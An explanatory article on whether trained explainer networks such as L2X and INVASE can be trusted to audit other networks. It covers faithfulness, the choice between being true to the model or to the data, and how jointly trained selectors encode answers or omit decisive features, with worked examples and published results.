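# Can a trained explainer network be trusted to audit another network?

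## What is a trained explainer, and what must an auditor be able to rely on?

A trained explainer is a neural network that learns to explain another neural network. A neural network's behavior depends on millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training, rather than on rules written by a programmer, so nobody can read the code to find out why it labeled one chest X-ray healthy and the next one diseased. Many tools look for such reasons by changing the input, running the network again, and observing how the output changes. A trained explainer instead takes an input, or a record of what the other network computed internally, and produces an explanation in a single pass, much as an image classifier produces a label. The technical literature mostly calls these tools amortized explainers, because the work of explaining moves into a training phase that is done once. The network that the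 explainer is meant to explain is the audited network, and an auditor is anyone who has to judge whether that network is fit to use.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) illustrate the auditor's difficulty in *Have We Learned to Explain?*. They ran L2X, an early trained explainer from *Learning to Explain* by Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, each an image of 28 by 28 pixels. L2X has two parts. A selector takes the whole image and picks out the pixels that matter, in this run exactly one. A predictor receives that pixel, with the other 783 blanked out, and predicts the digit. It was right 96.0% of the time, compared with 97.8% for a network given the full image.

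An auditor now has a picture of a seven with one dot on it, and a score that looks like strong evidence for the dot. But the dot can hardly be the reason the image counts as a seven, because a single pixel is one shade of gray, and plenty of threes and nines have ink in the same place. The selector had already classified the digit, and it passed the answer to the predictor through the dot's position. The auditor could not have learned this from the score, and with a less familiar input, such as a blood panel or a page of source code, could not have relied on common sense to notice the problem.

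### Experiment on every input, or train once

An input feature is one piece of a network's input, such as a pixel, a word, or a column in a table of patient data. A mask marks each feature as kept or hidden. Kept features retain their values, and a filler such as a zero or a gray patch replaces the hidden ones.

An experimenter can use masks to study one input at a time. Zeiler and Fergus slid a blank patch across an image and recorded how the classifier's output changed, in work that *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) calls pioneering. LIME, a widely used later method, makes many altered copies of one input, runs the network on all of them and fits the results with a simple linear formula, whose weights are the explanation. Shapley values, which come from game theory, are more thorough. They credit each feature with the change in the expected output when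 that feature is revealed, averaged over all the orders in which the features could be revealed.

These methods have the advantage of measuring the audited network's behavior directly. If hiding a dog's ears changes the output from "dog" to "seal", the ears made a difference to that network on that photograph. The difference is harder to interpret, because a photograph with gray holes in it may resemble nothing in the network's training data, and Jethani and colleagues point out that a network's output on such inputs is unpredictable.

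Computing exact Shapley values for d features takes 2ᵈ runs of the network, as Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon (2024) note in *Selective Explanations*. That is about a million runs for 20 features and about 10²³⁶ for a 784-pixel image of a digit. Sampling greatly reduces the number of runs, but according to *Learning to Explain*, LIME and Kernel SHAP (a sampling shortcut to Shapley values) still need thousands per input. That is too many for an auditor with a million transcripts from a large language model. Some methods avoid these repeated runs by tracing gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each part of the input. These methods are quick and need no training, but Schinagl and colleagues note that they often depend on a particular network design and can be biased toward low-level detail such as edges.

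A trained explainer needs a lot of computing up front. Its developers feed it a large body of inputs and adjust it until its explanations score well, or they train it to copy the output of a slow method. Each new input then takes one forward pass, a single trip through the explainer from input to output, which is why the survey *Efficient XAI Techniques* (2023) describes the time per explanation as constant. If training takes as much computing as a million runs of the audited network, and the experimental alternative needs a thousand runs per input, the trained explainer breaks even at roughly a thousand explanations. Training one isn't worthwhile for a lawyer contesting one refused loan, but it probably is for a bank that owes a reason to every applicant it turns down, at least until the bank updates its model, because the training must be repeated for each new audited network.

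A masking experiment gives the auditor a record of what the experimenter hid and how much the output changed, and the auditor can repeat any test in it. A highlighting explainer such as L2X provides only its answer, and it can produce that answer without running the audited network on that input. The answer is a prediction about which parts of the input matter, made by a network that may be as opaque as the one being audited.

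When a language model processes text, it computes a long vector of numbers, called an activation, at each layer and position. People can't read these vectors, so researchers have trained language models to put them into words. *Activation Oracles* (2025), for instance, presents models that answer plain-English questions about activations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a related tool as expensive to train and run, so nobody would choose it to save time. Another reason to want such tools is the growing concern, reported by Lindsey (2026) in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that auditors will catch fewer problems by reading a model's outputs and written reasoning, because more of the reasoning is never written down.

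### Faithful or merely plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue for separating two qualities of an explanation that people often confuse. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the network arrived at its output. They imagine a judge who receives a program's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the judge takes the explanation for the program's actual reasoning and it isn't, its persuasiveness makes things worse, because a less convincing explanation might have raised doubts.

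A careful expert who knows a few facts about a network can reject explanations that contradict them, even without understanding the whole network. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that experts can't spot unfaithful explanations by reading them, since anyone who understood the network well enough to judge would not need an explanation. This is a little too quick, because partial knowledge is enough to rule out some explanations. But an auditor usually knows few facts about an unfamiliar network to check explanations against.

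Explanations can help people make better decisions without accurately describing what the network relied on. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary tool that highlights random content words whenever the network is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this tool because they would learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, but every highlight would misrepresent what the network relied on. Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against grading explanations by the correct answers to the task, because an explainer must also account for the network's mistakes. Much of an auditor's work is understanding those mistakes.

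That leaves indirect tests, each of which relies on an assumption. An auditor can delete the features that an explanation ranks highest and see whether the output changes, which assumes that features contribute independently. An auditor can also check that similar inputs with similar outputs get similar explanations, which assumes that similar decisions come from similar reasoning. Neither assumption is safe for a large network. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem, since different proxies may capture different aspects of it and verdicts can vary across tasks and models. Because an explanation simplifies and so loses information, Jacovi and Goldberg would ask how faithful it is, on which tasks and for which inputs, rather than whether it is faithful.

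### Explaining the data or explaining the model

"Why is this a seven?" has two readings. It may be about what makes seven the right answer for the image, or about what made some particular network output "seven". The formal goal that Jethani and colleagues set out covers both. Find the smallest set of features for which

p(answer | selected features) = p(answer | whole input),

where p can describe either the true labels in the world or the outputs of a trained network. The same machinery serves for both, so it is easy to lose track of which one an explanation is about. The 96.0% in the digit case measures success at naming digits. On its own it is no evidence about how any other digit classifier works.

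The two readings can give different answers. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) show this in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* with a linear model that predicts five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. They left out body mass index, then computed Shapley values in two ways. The first breaks the statistical dependence between visible and hidden features and gives body mass index no credit. The second estimates the hidden features from the visible ones and gives body mass index some of the credit for the model's output, even though the model never receives it.

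A smaller example shows where that share comes from. A model outputs x₁ and ignores a second feature, x₂. Both features are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is 0.8, and both equal 1 in the input being explained. Before either is revealed, the expected output is 0. If x₂ is revealed first, the expected output rises to 0.8, because a high x₂ makes a high x₁ likely, and revealing x₁ then adds the remaining 0.2. If x₁ is revealed first, it gets the full credit of 1 and x₂ gets 0. Averaged over the two orders, x₁ gets 0.6 and x₂ gets 0.4, even though the model ignores x₂. If the features were uncorrelated, x₁ would get 1 and x₂ would get 0.

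Both splits are legitimate. A rejected loan applicant needs the 1 and 0, since changing x₂ alone will not change the bank model's output. A biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response cares little about any one model, and would rather spread credit over all the correlated genes worth testing. Auditors are nearly always in the applicant's position. Chen, Janizek and colleagues mention an exception: when developers have removed a sensitive attribute from the inputs, credit assigned to the missing attribute can reveal that other features are acting as proxies for it. Even in that case, the auditor has to know which kind of explanation they are reading.

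Whether a trained explainer's explanations are true to the model or to the data depends on how it was trained. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) presents an explainer that uses only the data and a model's predictions, without querying the model on altered inputs, and describes its explanations as necessarily true to the data. L2X is meant to explain the model, and *Explainability as statistical inference* (2022) places it in the setting where the target answers come from the fixed classifier being explained. However, *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that L2X in effect trains a surrogate, a separate network that learns to match the classifier's predictions, and uses it to score the selected features. L2X therefore finds features from which the surrogate can reproduce the audited network's answer. These may be the features the audited network used, but the procedure doesn't guarantee it.

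### What an auditor needs

Above all, the explainer's statements must be true of the audited network, to a degree that someone has established for the kind of input at hand. Training does not guarantee this. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) state in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that their training process does not explicitly reward faithfulness. It rewards text from which a second network can rebuild the activation, just as L2X rewards pixels from which a second network can predict the answer. Testing is needed to find out whether explanations that are useful to a second network are also true.

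The explainer's statements must also tell the auditor something that is not already visible. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) defines privileged information as information that an outsider can get by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model and reading its replies. Suppose a model processes a text about a woman named Alice, and the auditor uses an explainer to find out which country the model associates with her. The explainer might extract the country from the model's activations, or it might recover only the text, which the auditor already has, and add the country from its own knowledge. The reply would be the same in both cases. An unsurprising explanation can still be useful for confirming that a network relies on what it should, but only if the explanation would have been different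 had the network been different.

Finally, the auditor must be able to notice the explainer's errors without trusting the explainer. Monteiro Paes and colleagues warn that trained explainers occasionally diverge from the slower method they learned to imitate, and a wrong set of highlights looks much like a right one. The auditor can check highlights by rerunning the slow method on a sample of inputs, which takes less computation than running it on all of them. A high score from a network trained alongside the explainer can't replace this check, as the single-pixel example showed. Sentences about activations are harder to check consistently. Anthropic reports that its tool sometimes invents details of the text that the model was reading, which anyone can catch by looking at the text. False claims about the model's internal reasoning are harder to detect, so Anthropic's researchers try to corroborate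 findings by independent methods before fully trusting them.

This last need is hard to reconcile with the demand for something new. The auditor can most easily check claims about things it can already see, but most needs the explainer for claims about things nobody can see directly. A good record on the easily checked claims is evidence about the others only if the explainer makes similar errors on both.

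## How do selector–predictor explainers learn what to highlight?

Explainers that pair a selector with a predictor, such as L2X, score the selector by how well the predictor does. An image classifier can train on images that people have already labeled, but a network learning to highlight the important words in a review has no such labels, because nobody knows in advance which words mattered to the audited network. Developers could pay people to mark the words, but the explainer would then learn to imitate people's ideas of what ought to matter.

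### Short and sufficient

According to *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025), the first selector–predictor pair for text appeared in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016). Their system predicts ratings from written beer reviews and shows the words each rating is based on. They call these words a rationale, which must be short and must lead to nearly the same prediction as the whole review. The selector (their "generator") reads the full text and gives each word a probability of being selected. The predictor (their "encoder") receives only the words sampled from these probabilities and outputs a rating between 0 and 1.

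Write zₜ = 1 if the selector picks word t and zₜ = 0 if it doesn't. For a review with true rating y, the two networks together minimize

cost = (predicted rating − y)² + λ₁ Σ zₜ + λ₂ Σ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

The first term is large when the selected words are not enough to recover the rating. The second adds λ₁ for every selected word. The third adds λ₂ whenever the selection switches on or off, so three adjacent words in the middle of a review add 2λ₂, while three scattered words add 6λ₂. Without this third term, the rationale could be a few disconnected words that readers couldn't follow.

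Networks normally learn by following gradients, but a word is either in the rationale or out of it, so a tiny change to the selector's weights doesn't produce a tiny change in the rationale. Lei and colleagues used REINFORCE, which draws a few rationales at random from the selector's probabilities, computes the loss for each, and makes the low-loss ones more likely and the high-loss ones less likely. This works without a gradient through the choice of words. It is noisy, though, because it samples only a few of the possible selections, and an average review of about 145 words has more than 10⁴³ of them.

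This system explains its own predictions, not those of an existing network. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) distinguishes rationale models, which learn to produce rationales as part of their task, from methods that add explanations afterward. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions* argues that the selected words must have been responsible for the classification, because the predictor saw nothing else. This is true of the predictor, but the selector read the whole review, and its choice of words is also part of how the system reached its answer.

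### The features that carry the most information

L2X, which Chen and colleagues introduced two years later, applies the same arrangement to an existing network. The audited network supplies the answers, and L2X looks for the features that reveal the most about them. Its measure is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = E[ log ( p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ) ]

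Here E is the average over all pairs of x and y. If x and y are independent, p(x, y) equals p(x) p(y), so the logarithm and the information are both zero. Suppose a network classifies half of all reviews as positive. Before reading anything, an observer has 1 bit of uncertainty about the network's verdict. If one word lets the observer guess the verdict correctly 90% of the time, whether the word suggests a positive or a negative verdict, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the word provides about 0.53 bits of information.

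In L2X, the user fixes a number of features, k, and the goal is to find the selector that maximizes the mutual information I(X_S; Y). Here S is the set of k features the selector picks for a given input, X_S is their values, and Y is the audited network's output. Chen and colleagues prove that the best set for an input is the one that allows the shortest average message for reporting the network's output to someone who knows only the selected features.

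Unfortunately, nobody can compute this quantity for a typical network. It requires P(Y | x_S), the spread of the network's outputs over all the inputs that share those k values. Chen and colleagues substitute a learned estimate, Q(Y | x_S), and rely on the fact that an estimate can't beat the truth on average:

E[ log P(Y | X_S) ] ≥ E[ log Q(Y | X_S) ]

The two sides are equal only when Q matches P. Adding the observer's initial uncertainty about Y to both sides turns the left side into the mutual information and the right side into a variational lower bound, which never exceeds the mutual information. In the example, if Q assigns probability 0.7 to the verdict that the word makes 90% likely, the bound is 0.36 bits, while the mutual information is 0.53 bits. Training can raise the bound by improving Q, which narrows this gap, or by improving the selector, which raises the mutual information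 itself.

In principle, L2X needs a separate predictor, Q, for every possible set of features, which would mean about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ predictors for choosing 10 words out of 400. Chen and colleagues instead use one network for all the sets, and give it the full-length input with zeros in place of everything the selector left out.

### Gradients through a yes-or-no choice

L2X avoids REINFORCE by making the choice slightly soft during training. To draw one word, the selector assigns each word i a probability pᵢ, and the training program adds random noise Gᵢ from a particular bell-like distribution, the Gumbel, to log pᵢ. Picking the word with the largest total would select word i with probability exactly pᵢ. Picking the largest has no useful gradient, however, so the program computes a weight for every word instead:

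Cᵢ = exp((log pᵢ + Gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log pⱼ + Gⱼ)/τ)

The temperature τ controls how close this comes to choosing a single word. For example, if three words have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and receive noise of 0.2, 0.5 and −0.4, a temperature of 1 gives them weights of 0.57, 0.38 and 0.05, which is a blend. At 0.1, the setting in L2X, the weights are 0.98, 0.02 and almost exactly 0. Nearly all the weight is now on the first word, but the weights still change smoothly with the probabilities, so gradients can pass from the predictor back to the selector. To select k words, L2X repeats the draw k times and keeps each word's largest weight. Some draws may land on the same word, so L2X can select fewer than k words.

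L2X trains its selector with the Concrete, or Gumbel-softmax, relaxation, which replaces the all-or-nothing choice of features with a softened, noisy version. *The Concrete Distribution* (2016) explains that the resulting gradients have low variance but are slightly wrong for the original problem, because they are computed for the softened one. After training, L2X drops the noise and returns the k features with the highest scores.

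Developers soon used the trick for text rationales as well. *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales* (2018) used it to train the beer-review design for "fast and stable convergence", and *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) still uses a variant to train a generator and a predictor jointly.

### A different number of features for each input

L2X highlights the same number of features on every input, which is awkward if one patient's prognosis depends on two measurements and another's on five. *INVASE* (Yoon, Jordon and Schaar, 2019) removed that restriction. Its selector gives each feature its own probability of being included, then decides whether to include it by a separate biased coin flip, known as a Bernoulli draw. Each included feature incurs a penalty λ, so the selector adds a feature only where it improves the prediction enough to outweigh the penalty.

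INVASE goes back to REINFORCE-style training and reduces the noise with a third network, the baseline, which predicts the answer from the full input. In the procedure that Yoon (2020) describes in *End-to-End Machine Learning Frameworks for Medicine*, the training program subtracts the baseline's loss from the predictor's loss before it updates the selector. The selector's score therefore depends on how well the selected features predict the answer compared with the full input, and a selection no longer scores badly just because the input is hard. Jethani and colleagues point out that subtracting the baseline's loss leaves the objective unchanged, because that loss is the same whatever the selector picks.

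An auditor should check whether the explainer was trained on labels from a dataset or on the outputs of an existing model. Yoon allows either, but *Explaining by Removing* notes that INVASE's predictor learns from the true labels, not from the baseline network's predictions, and concludes that INVASE explains its own predictor.

### The shared objective and one training step

Jethani and colleagues write L2X and INVASE as versions of one problem:

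maximize E[ log q(y | m(x, s)) − λ|s| ]

The selector reads input x and draws a mask s. The function m hides the features that s leaves out, q is the probability that the predictor gives to the answer y, and |s| is the number of features kept. The average runs over inputs, answers and sampled masks. L2X replaces the λ penalty with its hard limit of k features. The beer-review system nearly fits this objective too. Minimizing squared error is equivalent to maximizing log-probability if errors follow a normal distribution with fixed variance, but the system also adds a penalty for scattered words.

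Consider one step on the review "The plot drags but the acting is superb", which the audited network has called positive. Let λ be 0.05. The selector currently gives "superb" a probability of 0.6, "drags" 0.5, "acting" 0.4 and "but" 0.2. The baseline network, reading all eight words, gives "positive" a probability of 0.80, whose natural logarithm is −0.22. The training program draws two masks:

| Words drawn | Predictor's probability of "positive" | Log-probability | Penalty | Score | Score relative to baseline |
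|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| acting, superb | 0.95 | −0.05 | 0.10 | −0.15 | +0.07 |
| drags | 0.20 | −1.61 | 0.05 | −1.66 | −1.44 |

Both raw scores are negative. Without the baseline, the update would lower the probability of both draws, and the selector would learn only because the update pushed the second down harder. Subtracting the baseline gives the first draw a small positive score, so the update raises its probability.

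For each word, the update multiplies the relative score by (s − p), where s is 1 if the draw included the word and 0 if it didn't, and p is the word's probability. Averaged over the two draws, this moves the selector's internal score for "superb" by about +0.45 and for "drags" by about −0.38, before multiplying by the learning rate. "But" also gets +0.14, although neither draw included it, because the bad draw left it out. This is noise in REINFORCE, which takes many draws to average out. L2X would instead pass the softened word weights to the predictor and follow the gradient back through them.

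The predictor learns in the same step. It receives "acting" and "superb" with the answer "positive", then "drags" with the answer "positive", and adjusts its weights to make that answer more probable in both cases.

### What the original tests measured

Lei and colleagues used a corpus of about 1.5 million beer reviews. In 994 of them, people had marked which sentences discuss which aspect of the beer. The selector kept between 7% and 14% of the text, and the selected words fell in the right sentences 96.3% of the time for appearance, 95.1% for smell and 80.2% for palate. The figures for a network that weights all the words instead of selecting some were 80.6%, 88.4% and 65.3%. This is good evidence that the selector can find the text about the aspect being rated without training on marked sentences. It is weaker evidence about which words the prediction depends on, since a word in a sentence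 about smell can contribute nothing to the predicted smell rating. The result also depended on the choice of training data. Drinkers who like a beer's smell tend to like everything else about it, so the researchers trained on subsets of 80,000 to 90,000 reviews chosen to weaken those correlations.

They also tried the method on AskUbuntu, a technical help forum, where the task was to find earlier questions similar to a new one. Searching with only the selected words, 11.6% of the question text, scored 54.6 on mean average precision, which rises as similar questions move up the ranking. The full body of the question scored 53.0 and the title alone 60.0. So the method removed a lot of useless text, but the titles people had written still worked better for search.

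Synthetic data allows a more direct test because the experimenter writes the formula that produces the labels, and so knows which features it uses. Chen and colleagues used four such formulas. L2X ranked the relevant features better than its rivals on two, including one where the relevant features change from input to input, and roughly tied with the best rival on the other two. Yoon compared methods on six datasets with 11 features each. On the three where the relevant features change with the input, INVASE found 99.8%, 84.8% and 90.1% of them, while L2X found 79.5%, 74.8% and 83.3%. Some of that gap arises because L2X must select the same number of features, k, for every input. In the first of the three datasets, each input has either three or five relevant features, but L2X had to pick four.

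Neither method was reliably better than simpler tools. Where the relevant features were the same for every input, an ensemble of decision trees found all of them and selected no irrelevant ones, while INVASE missed 8% on one dataset. With 100 features instead of 11, L2X found only 6.1% of the relevant features on the first dataset, where INVASE found all of them. On the fourth dataset, INVASE found 66.3% of the relevant features, and 40.5% of the features it selected were irrelevant.

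These scores compare highlights with the formula behind the data, but an auditor needs to know which features the network uses. Chen and colleagues inferred from their trained network's low error rate that it used the same features as the formula, which is probably fine for a simple formula. On real data nobody has the formula, so they used a measure they call post-hoc accuracy. They blanked out everything except the selected features, ran the audited network again, and checked whether its verdict stayed the same. On a test set of 25,000 IMDB movie reviews, ten words preserved a convolutional network's verdict more than 90% of the time. For a second network, which processes reviews sentence by sentence, a single sentence preserved the verdict about 85% of the time. On images of threes and eights, four of the 49 patches preserved it 95.8% of the time.

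That last figure is similar to the 96.0% from the single-pixel example but measures something different. In that example, L2X's own predictor named the digit. Post-hoc accuracy uses the audited network's prediction instead, and because that network never trained alongside the selector, it could not have learned what the selector's choices signal. This makes post-hoc accuracy the most relevant of the original tests for an auditor. Jethani and colleagues object to it because of a familiar problem with masks: the audited network never trained on reviews consisting of ten words and hundreds of blanks. Chen and colleagues also report post-hoc accuracy only for L2X, so it is unclear how well ten words chosen by LIME would have done.

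They then showed the ten words to people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and asked whether the review was favorable. Over 500 reviews, the answers matched the network's verdict 84.4% of the time, slightly more than the 83.3% for people who read the whole review. The selected words therefore carry sentiment for human readers, but a selector could also achieve this by picking emotive words the network ignored, so the experiment tests plausibility.

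INVASE's tests on medical records have even less to do with explanation. Yoon tested whether discarding the unselected features helps a model predict deaths. The score was the chance that the model ranks a random patient who died above a random one who survived. Selection raised it from 0.720 to 0.722 at three years for 40,409 heart-failure patients, and from 0.657 to 0.673 at ten years for 38,001 people from prostate cancer screening trials. These gains are small, and even a real improvement in prediction wouldn't show whether the highlighted measurements were the right ones.

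### A scorer that trains on the selector's choices

In the derivation of L2X, the predictor approximates P(Y | x_S), the distribution of the output given the selected values. Learning this distribution would require training on those values from all the inputs where they occur, but in joint training the predictor receives them only from inputs where this particular selector picked them. If the selector showed the word "drags" alone mostly for positive reviews, the predictor would learn that "drags" alone means positive, and the selector would score well for showing it. An explainer can therefore encode the answer in its choice of features.

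Yoon noticed a milder consequence in INVASE's own results. In one synthetic dataset, the sign of the eleventh feature determines whether the label depends on features 1 and 2 or on features 7 to 10. When the sign was negative, INVASE almost never selected the eleventh feature, even though it is needed to know which rule applies. According to Yoon, the predictor had in effect become two networks, one for each group of features. The selector used the eleventh feature to choose which group to pass on, and that group determined which rule the predictor applied.

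## How can an explainer hide the answer in its choice of features?

When a selector and a predictor train together, the selector's choice of features can become a code for the answer. Jethani and colleagues call this encoding, meaning that the choice carries information about the answer beyond what the features' values carry.

The code can arise from the selector's random starting weights, without anyone programming it. Suppose that an explainer may show one pixel per image, and that the images are ones and sevens in equal numbers. Pixels A and B are black background in every image, so their values don't help distinguish the digits. The selector's starting weights make it show A for 55% of sevens and 45% of ones, and B for the rest. After receiving A alone, the predictor's best estimate is therefore a 55% chance of "seven". Showing A on a seven scores log 0.55, or −0.60, while showing B scores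 log 0.45, or −0.80. Training therefore pushes the selector toward A on sevens and, by the same arithmetic, toward B on ones. This makes the predictor more confident, which widens the gap between the scores, until the selector shows A for every seven and B for every one.

The single-pixel explanations of MNIST digits look like the end result of such a process. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) note in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* that the selected pixel is a black background pixel, like A and B in this example.

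### How much a selection can carry

Naming one of ten digits takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. The choice of one pixel out of 784 can carry log₂ 784, or about 9.6 bits, nearly three times as much. There are about 2.4 trillion ways to choose five pixels, so a choice of five can carry about 41 bits.

A limit on the number of features therefore does little to prevent encoding, and a penalty on each feature encourages it. If an explainer needs 40 pixels to show the strokes of a seven, it incurs a penalty of 40λ, but it incurs only λ if it encodes the answer in a single pixel. Tuning can also encourage encoding. For each explainer, Jethani and colleagues chose the setting that selected the fewest pixels while keeping accuracy within 5% of that of a network given the full image. L2X met that standard with one pixel, the smallest number they tried.

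They also prove that, under fairly ordinary conditions, a jointly trained explainer scores best by using a code. Suppose the input has D features and fully determines the answer, which is one of K classes, with K no larger than D. If the penalty rises with every selected feature, the explainer with the best possible score selects at most one feature.

The proof relies on there being D ways to select a single feature, so every class can have its own. The selector picks the feature assigned to the correct class, and the predictor then names that class with certainty, which no other explainer can improve on. An explainer that selects more features incurs a higher penalty for the same prediction. The lemma is stated with "at most" one feature because selecting no features can also identify a class. Jethani and colleagues saw signs of this in BASE-X, a jointly trained explainer they used for comparison,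 which selected only a few pixels or none for the digits one and seven.

These conditions fit an audit better than they fit most data. Doctors may disagree about an X-ray, so the image doesn't fully determine the label. But a trained classifier normally gives the same output each time it runs on the same image, so the image does determine the explainer's target if that target is the classifier's output.

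Uncertainty doesn't help much anyway. If the right output is a forecast, such as 70% "seven" and 30% "one", the code has to identify a forecast instead of a class. Jethani and colleagues show that the explainer needs at most J features on average, where J is the smallest number for which

C(D, 0) + C(D, 1) + … + C(D, J) ≥ number of different forecasts

Here C(D, i) is the number of ways to choose i features out of D. With ten digits and probabilities in steps of 10%, there are 92,378 possible forecasts. Selecting at most one pixel gives only 785 codes, but selecting at most two gives 307,721, which is enough to transmit any of these forecasts.

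### Codes that look like explanations

A highlighted background pixel looks wrong, but an explainer can also encode the answer in its choice of relevant features. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand, 2024) gives a small example in which the input has two independent features, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the answer is their sum.

| x₁ | x₂ | What the selector shows | Answer |
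|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | x₁ = 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | x₂ = 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | x₂ = 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | nothing | 0 |

The predictor can output the correct sum every time, although the selector never shows both features and on average shows fewer than one. On its own, x₂ = 1 is consistent with a sum of 1 or 2. But this selector shows x₂ = 1 only when x₁ is 0, so the sum must be 1.

Puli and colleagues turn this difference into a definition. Let v be the set of features the explainer selects and a their values. The explanation encodes if, for some selections that actually occur,

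p(answer | the explainer selected v, and v has values a) ≠ p(answer | v has values a)

In the table, the left side gives the answer 1 a probability of 100% when the selector shows x₂ = 1, and the right side gives it 50%. An explainer that always selects the same features can't encode the answer in its choice, because that choice never changes.

The definition also covers highlights that most readers would accept. In an example from Puli and colleagues, a review reads "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great." An explainer could infer from "not great" that the review is negative and then highlight "terrible". That word describes the reviewer's day, but it is stronger evidence of a bad review when seen alone.

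Oosterhuis and colleagues tested for encoding by checking whether explainers scored better than they could without it. They built a problem with ten yes-or-no features and the answer (x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + … + x₉x₁₀)², and gave each explainer all 1,024 possible inputs. Because they knew the whole problem, they could closely approximate the lowest error an explainer can reach without encoding, for each number of selected features. L2X and INVASE both had errors below that limit. This is unusually strong evidence of encoding, because skill at picking relevant features can't produce errors that low. The test only works for toy problems, though, because nobody can compute the limit for real images or text.

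### Leaving out the feature that decides

Jethani and colleagues describe a model that predicts whether patients with chest pain will die. One of its inputs is troponin, a substance in the blood that indicates heart injury. If a patient's troponin is abnormal, the useful evidence is in the images of the heart, but if it is normal, the pain may have another cause and the chest X-ray is more useful. Troponin is a control-flow feature because it determines which other features matter.

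A jointly trained selector can use the troponin result to choose which image to pass on, then leave the result out of the explanation. This doesn't make the predictor less accurate, because it receives heart images only when troponin is abnormal, so the type of image already indicates the result. Adding troponin to the explanation would add a penalty of λ without improving any prediction. Jethani and colleagues prove that when the answer follows a decision tree whose branches end in separate sets of features, the best-scoring explanation omits the features that determine the branch.

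For an auditor this may be worse than the dot on the seven, because every highlighted feature is relevant and nothing looks wrong. Suppose a bank's model applies one rule to applicants under 30 and another to everyone else. The explainer highlights income for the younger applicants and existing debts for the rest, but never age. An auditor checking for age discrimination would see no sign that the model uses age unless they compared explanations across age groups.

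Jethani and colleagues measured how often this happens using synthetic data like Yoon's, where the eleventh feature decides which rule applies. A correct explainer would therefore select that feature for every input. L2X selected it for 24.3%, 31.2% and 61.5% of inputs on the three datasets, and INVASE for 41.1%, 47.2% and 37.6%. The lemma implies a rate of zero for a perfectly trained explainer, and Jethani and colleagues attribute INVASE's rates above zero to incomplete training. L2X has to select a fixed number of features, so when that number is large enough, its training doesn't favor leaving out the eleventh.

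Oosterhuis and colleagues repeated the test and, on the first two datasets, found rates of 56.5% and 51.0% for L2X, and 56% and 40.7% for INVASE. L2X's rate on the first dataset was more than twice what Jethani and colleagues measured, so the figures evidently depend on the training setup. Still, both teams found that the explainers often omitted a feature that always matters.

### Why the omission rate is often near one half

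*Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) explains these rates better. It studies "switch features", which affect the answer only through the range their value falls in. One of its examples is a café whose profit depends on coffee and hot chocolate sales when the temperature is below 20°C, and on coffee, iced coffee and iced tea sales when it is warmer. Every day's profit depends on the temperature, but only on whether it is below 20°C.

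Suppose an honest explainer always shows the temperature. Its selector could be changed to hide the temperature on warm days, and its predictor to treat a missing temperature as "warm", so that leaving the feature out becomes a code for its value. Every prediction would stay the same, but the explanations for warm days would be one feature shorter, so the altered pair would score better under the usual training objective. The honest explainer is therefore never the best one under that objective.

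This argument covers more cases than the decision-tree lemma. Jethani and colleagues' proof requires each branch to use a separate set of features, but here coffee sales matter in both kinds of weather. The answer can also be a number instead of a class, and the switch can affect the answer directly. For example, if a kiosk sells ice cream only on days of at least 25°C, an explainer can hide the temperature on all colder days, although nothing else affects the answer then.

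An explainer can omit a switch feature at least as often as the feature falls in its most common range. If 70% of days are warm, it can omit the temperature on 70% of days. In the synthetic data, the eleventh feature is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the explainer can omit it 50% of the time. Over 20 runs on each dataset, INVASE correctly selected the feature about 51% of the time and L2X about 58%. The argument also fits Yoon's earlier observation that INVASE almost never selected this feature when it was negative, as if omitting it signalled a negative value.

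The theorem shows only that such codes exist and score better, and training may find a different code or none. When Ellinson and colleagues made the features correlated and ran each dataset once at each level of correlation, INVASE's average selection rate ranged from 5.9% to 84.4%. An auditor who trained a single explainer would not know where in that range it fell.

They also found that nearly all of INVASE's overall error came from the eleventh feature, which decided which rule applied. In their main test, INVASE found 90%, 83% and 90% of the relevant features on the three datasets. When they corrected that feature by hand, the figures rose to 99.9%, 99.8% and 99.9%.

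### A predictor that never learned the code

The predictor's own score can't reveal a code that the predictor has learned. Jethani and colleagues therefore propose EVAL-X, which scores explanations with a separate predictor that never trains on the explainer's selections. In each of its training examples, a coin flip for each feature determines whether that feature is hidden. Because the coin flips don't depend on the input, the set of visible features carries no information about the answer, and the predictor can learn only from their values. The auditor then gives the EVAL-X predictor the explainer's selections and compares its accuracy with that of the explainer's own predictor.

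| Data | Explainer | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| MNIST digits | INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| Chest X-rays | L2X | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Chest X-rays | INVASE | 74.3% | 52.3% |

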